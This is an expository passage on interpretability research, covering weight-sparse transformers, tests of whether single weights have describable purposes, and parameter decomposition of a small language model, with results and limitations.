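Another approach is to prevent the weights from becoming tangled by setting most of them to zero during training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this with language models trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, the program keeps the largest entries in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. The number it keeps falls gradually from all of the weights to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Although this selects weights by size, training continues after each cut and can still correct a large weight that harms the predictions.

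The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of connected components, or circuit, that could still do it with all other components fixed at their average activation. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same training loss. The quotation mark circuit has nine connections. In it, two MLP units detect a quotation mark and its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

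The researchers also used a circuit to predict a failure. In one model, an attention head tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text. A longer list should dilute the average, and when they lengthened the list, the model began to close nested lists with too few brackets. This is stronger evidence than a plausible label, because the prediction could have been wrong.

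Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether single weights in such models have a describable purpose across all kinds of text. They removed each weight in turn, recorded where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for those places. One weight, for example, mattered at the words "import" and "from". They then tested the rule by keeping the weight only where the rule applied. If the rule was right, this should restore most of the lost performance, and keeping the weight only in the other places should restore little. They required a score of 0.75 out of 1 and rejected rules that applied to more than half of all positions.

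| Model | Non-zero weights passing on the text used to write the rule | Passing reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, short stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Testing on new text made a large difference, since without it one might have concluded that an eighth of the weights in Pythia-70m had a clear purpose. Even in the sparse models, most non-zero weights failed the test. Some of them may have a purpose that the rules could not express, because the rules used only a few neighbouring tokens. The percentages varied by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same. Successful rules describe when a weight matters but do not explain what it computes.

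The main drawback of sparse training is that it makes models less capable. For a fixed total number of parameters, fewer non-zero weights give smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also tried to link a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, but the results are preliminary. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* cites a replication by Drori, who found that some circuits in sparse models were easy to interpret but did not match the model's actual computation.

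### Learning the factors from the model's behaviour

Parameter decomposition keeps the original network and still splits its weights into factors, but chooses the factors by what they do on real data. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, writes all the weights of a network as a sum of components. It looks for simple components, only a few of which are needed for any one input. It recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, including some with features in superposition. But each component is as large as the whole network, so the method takes a lot of computation. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, uses rank-one components and tests which are needed by removing others at random.

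*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, extended this to a complete small language model. Like SVD, the method writes each weight matrix as a sum of pieces uᵣvᵣᵀ. But the directions do not have to be perpendicular, and there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so each feature in superposition can have its own piece. An auxiliary network estimates how important each piece is at each token, from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 0 should be removable at that token, wholly or in part, without changing the model's output. Training reduces the number of important pieces while keeping the output close to the original.

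The unimportant pieces must be removable in any combination, not just all together. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the score by 5, so the method has to count both as important. To enforce this, the training procedure removes pieces at random and also searches for the combination whose removal does the most damage. This test matters because weights can cancel each other, as the position weights in the tiny language model did.

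The researchers applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 pieces available, 9,972 remained in use, and on average only 205 were important at each token. When they repeated the decomposition with half to four times as many pieces available, the number in use hardly changed. This is an advantage over NMF, whose factors can change with the number requested.

The decomposition reproduces the model only approximately. The original model has a loss of 2.71. The loss is 2.72 with all the pieces, and between 2.94 and 3.02 with only those marked as important, depending on the cut-off. The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12 per cent of its training, so the pieces marked as unimportant contain much of what it learned later.

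The method also fails under a longer search for damaging combinations. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160 steps, compared with 67 when every weight matrix was set to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but this result means the supposedly unimportant pieces can still matter a great deal together. They also saw signs that some pieces had two unrelated functions, depending on whether the input's projection on v was positive or negative, which is also a problem with singular vectors.

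Learned pieces do not automatically remove interference either. One can still calculate virtual weights between the pieces of one layer and those of the next, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* expects these to contain similar interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that nobody has yet tested whether parameter decomposition separates intended connections from interference in a network where the interference is known.

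Even the assumption that weights are a sum of separate mechanisms may be wrong. Olah and colleagues give the example of a network that has to double two features, x and y, but has only one dimension for both. It can store x as a positive value and y as a negative one, as long as they do not occur together. A single weight of 2 then doubles whichever is present. Adding a separate doubling mechanism for each feature would give an incorrect weight of 4. One could treat the shared weight as a single component, but in higher dimensions features may share their weights only partly, which makes it much less clear how to divide the weights.
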